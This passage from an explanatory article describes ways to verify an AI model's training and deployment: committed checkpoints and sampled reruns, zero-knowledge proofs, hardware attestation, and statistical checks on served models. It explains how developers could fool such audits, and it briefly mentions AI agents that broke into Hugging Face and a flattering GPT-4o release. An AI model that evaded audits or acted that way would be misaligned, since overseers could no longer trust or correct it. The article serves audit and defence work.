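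However, the test requires knowing the original order. Zhipu could have run it on Solar, but Upstage and the ministry's experts would have needed Zhipu's records, and they would have had to trust that the order was genuine and random. Like parameter comparison, the test detects a copied model but doesn't show that a company which copied nobody used the data it claims.

### Recomputing part of the training

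To check the data, an auditor can repeat some of the training. Before training begins, the developer publishes a fingerprint of the data in its planned order, the training code, and the random seed, which is the number a computer uses to generate the starting parameters. The fingerprint is a short string calculated from a file. Changing a single letter of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same one. Publishing the fingerprint therefore commits the developer to its account without revealing the data, code, or seed.

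During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and also publishes their fingerprints. The auditor later picks some of the segments between checkpoints. For each one, the developer reveals the starting checkpoint and the training data used in that segment. The auditor reruns the training and compares the result with the ending checkpoint. The seed matters most for the first segment because it lets the auditor recreate the random starting parameters, which is what the South Korean rule required.

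*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a version of this and tested it on image classifiers, but other researchers then forged records that passed. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a stronger form, proof of training data, which includes the advance commitment to a seed. It also relies on the fact that a model briefly predicts text better just after training on it. If a developer lists a document it never used, the next checkpoint won't show the expected improvement on that document. This check takes little compute because the auditor only has to run the checkpoint. It is less effective at exposing text that the developer used but left off the list, since the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

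How much an auditor learns from the reruns depends on how many segments are false. If the developer has falsified a fraction *f* of them and the auditor rechecks 300 at random, then

$$\text{chance of catching at least one} = 1-(1-f)^{300}$$

If 1% of a training run's segments are false, an auditor who rechecks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This matches the 3/*n* rule, under which *n* clean checks give 95% confidence that the false share is below about 3/*n*. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, the chance falls to about 3%. In a run of 10,000 segments with one false, the auditor would have to recheck 9,500 to have a 95% chance of finding it, repeating nearly all of the training.

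A company could pass off a stolen model as its own, the biggest lie it could tell, by falsifying only one segment. It could train honestly from random parameters for a while, swap in the stolen model, and continue honestly from there. Only the segment with the swap would fail a check. But the parameters would change far more in that segment than ordinary training could change them, so an auditor should check the segments with the largest parameter changes as well as a random sample. To avoid such a large change, the company would have to spread it over many segments, and the random sample would then probably include at least one of them.

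A small amount of harmful text is harder to find because it causes no such jump. Dividing MAI-Thinking-1's 30 trillion pretraining tokens into 10,000 segments would put 3 billion tokens in each. Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's general behavior with 6,000 short examples, which would fill only a tiny part of one segment.

This checking would require considerable computation and storage. Rechecking 300 of those 10,000 segments would take 3% of the original pretraining computation, and the original run used about 8,000 specialised processors. The developer would also have to keep its checkpoints. If each parameter takes up 12 bytes, including the extra numbers that the training software needs to resume, one checkpoint of MAI-Thinking-1 is about 11.5 terabytes, and 10,000 would take up 115 petabytes. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters,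 and MAI-Thinking-1 has nearly 8,000 times as many.

The auditor also needs computers that reproduce the original arithmetic. Processors round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and these differences grow over thousands of steps. An auditor can tolerate small mismatches, but a dishonest developer could exploit that tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports exact matches between different types of processor, with models of up to 117 million parameters. Microsoft AI used deterministic code for part of its pretraining calculations, which should make a rerun on the same equipment easier.

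Reinforcement learning is harder to recreate. At Microsoft, some copies of the model attempted problems while the training software was updating the parameters, and an attempt could come from a version up to 40 steps old. The order in which attempts arrived depended on the timing of thousands of machines. An auditor couldn't recreate that order, so the developer would have to save every attempt, and the auditor would have to check separately that the right version of the model had produced it.

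Even a perfect rerun also doesn't show whether the training text came from people or from a rival's model. If Microsoft had secretly trained on a competitor's answers, the rerun would still reproduce the checkpoint exactly. The auditor would have to read the data and trace it to its suppliers, which requires contracts and crawl logs more than computing power.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

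A developer that doesn't want an auditor to see its data or parameters can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing what went into it. The developer translates the training program into a very large set of equations and uses them to produce a short proof that the committed data and code led to the committed parameters. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and because it covers every step, the check would catch even a single false segment.

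Producing the proof is extremely slow. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on an image classifier with 10 million parameters, trained on 16 pictures per step. Proving each step took about 15 minutes of computing, though checking the final proof took only 130 milliseconds. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and MAI-Thinking-1 has about 96,000 times as many parameters as the classifier. Better methods and more machines will reduce the time, but by late 2026 nobody was close to producing such a proof for a full training run of a leading model.

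The checker has to trust the cryptography and the translation of the calculation into equations, but not the developer or its computers. The proof covers only the calculation. It can show that a hidden dataset produced these parameters, but to establish that the dataset was licensed, someone would also have to inspect it or the developer would have to prove further facts about it.

### Letting the hardware vouch

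Secure hardware is much faster. Some processors contain a secret key that the manufacturer installed. When such a processor runs a program in its protected mode, it takes a fingerprint of the code and uses the key to sign a record of what it ran, a process called attestation. For training, the signed records could link each checkpoint to the data and code that produced the next one. An auditor would then check signatures instead of repeating the work.

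The slowdown from protected mode can be small. When Phala Network tested Nvidia's H100 processors in 2024, protected mode slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%, and by almost nothing on the largest model tested, which had 70 billion parameters. The tests ran finished models on very few processors. Training links thousands of processors that exchange data constantly, so the slowdown could be greater.

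The weak point of hardware attestation is that an auditor has to trust the manufacturer, the secrecy of the keys and the physical security of the machines. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to read the memory traffic of protected servers. They extracted keys from systems with Intel and AMD processors, forged attestations, and showed that the same approach could undermine Nvidia's protection. Chipmakers usually reply that their designs aren't meant to stop attackers who can open the machine. That limit is reasonable for a bank that rents servers in a guarded data centre, but the developer being audited owns the building and can open the machines.

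Inspectors could reduce the risk with seals, cameras and surprise visits, or a third party could run the data centre where the training takes place. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on Nvidia processors in its own cluster, but Microsoft AI says it is designing its models together with the company's own chips. If a future model ran on those chips, verification would be harder because Microsoft would make the model, the processor and the key used to vouch for both.

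### Is this the model people are using?

An auditor might verify every step of a model's training, but that model may not be the one users get. Companies keep several versions, update them often, and may serve a compressed copy to save money. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o under the same name as its predecessor.

The simplest safeguard is for the audit report to state the fingerprint of the parameters. Secure hardware on the company's servers can then attest that it loaded a file with that fingerprint before it answered a request. The fingerprint should also cover the standing instructions, filters and tools, because these can greatly change the model's behaviour, as OpenAI found after the July break-in.

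Without such hardware, an auditor can compare the public service with the audited copy. Suppose the audited copy answers a question with "blue" 70% of the time. In 1,000 requests to the public service, the auditor should see about 700 blues, and chance would rarely move this by more than 30. If the service answers "blue" 600 times, it differs from the audited copy. The auditor should use many secret questions and ordinary customer accounts, because a company that recognised the auditor could send those requests to the audited copy. This test is inexpensive and works on a model of any size, but it wouldn't detect a model that behaves differently only in response to a rare trigger. A harmless change in how the service rounds numbers could also cause a false alarm.

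Zero-knowledge proofs are more practical here than for training, because the developer has to prove only one answer at a time. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) proved in under 15 minutes that a particular 13-billion-parameter model had produced a given output. No company could do that for every customer, but it could publish a fingerprint of each answer as it goes out, and an auditor could then demand proofs for a random sample. If the company used a different model for 1% of its answers, 300 such proofs would catch it with the same 95% probability as before.

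The company's internal models need the same checks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not running in a public product, so checking the public service would not have covered them.

### A complete record and a wrong forecast

With enough money and cooperation, an auditor could establish where a model's data came from, confirm that its parameters started out random, replay a sample of its training, and match the trained model to the version in use. The developer might still have a poor idea of what the training would do.

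Microsoft AI describes an example from an earlier generation of its models. The team prepared two mixtures of the same sources, one with more science and mathematics and the other about half code. Small models had done better on scientific text with the science-heavy mixture, so the team expected the same at larger scale. It then trained two bigger models, each with 23 billion active parameters, on about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy model led on scientific text at first, but the other model caught up about halfway through training and finished ahead.

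Microsoft had chosen every source and controlled every step, and the two runs differed only in the proportions of those sources. Afterwards the team noticed that two repetitive scientific sources made up 11.8% of one mixture and 0.3% of the other. It hypothesizes that the repetition helped small models more than big ones. An auditor who replayed both runs in full would have confirmed the data, the code and the parameters, but would have had no more reason than Microsoft to expect the result.
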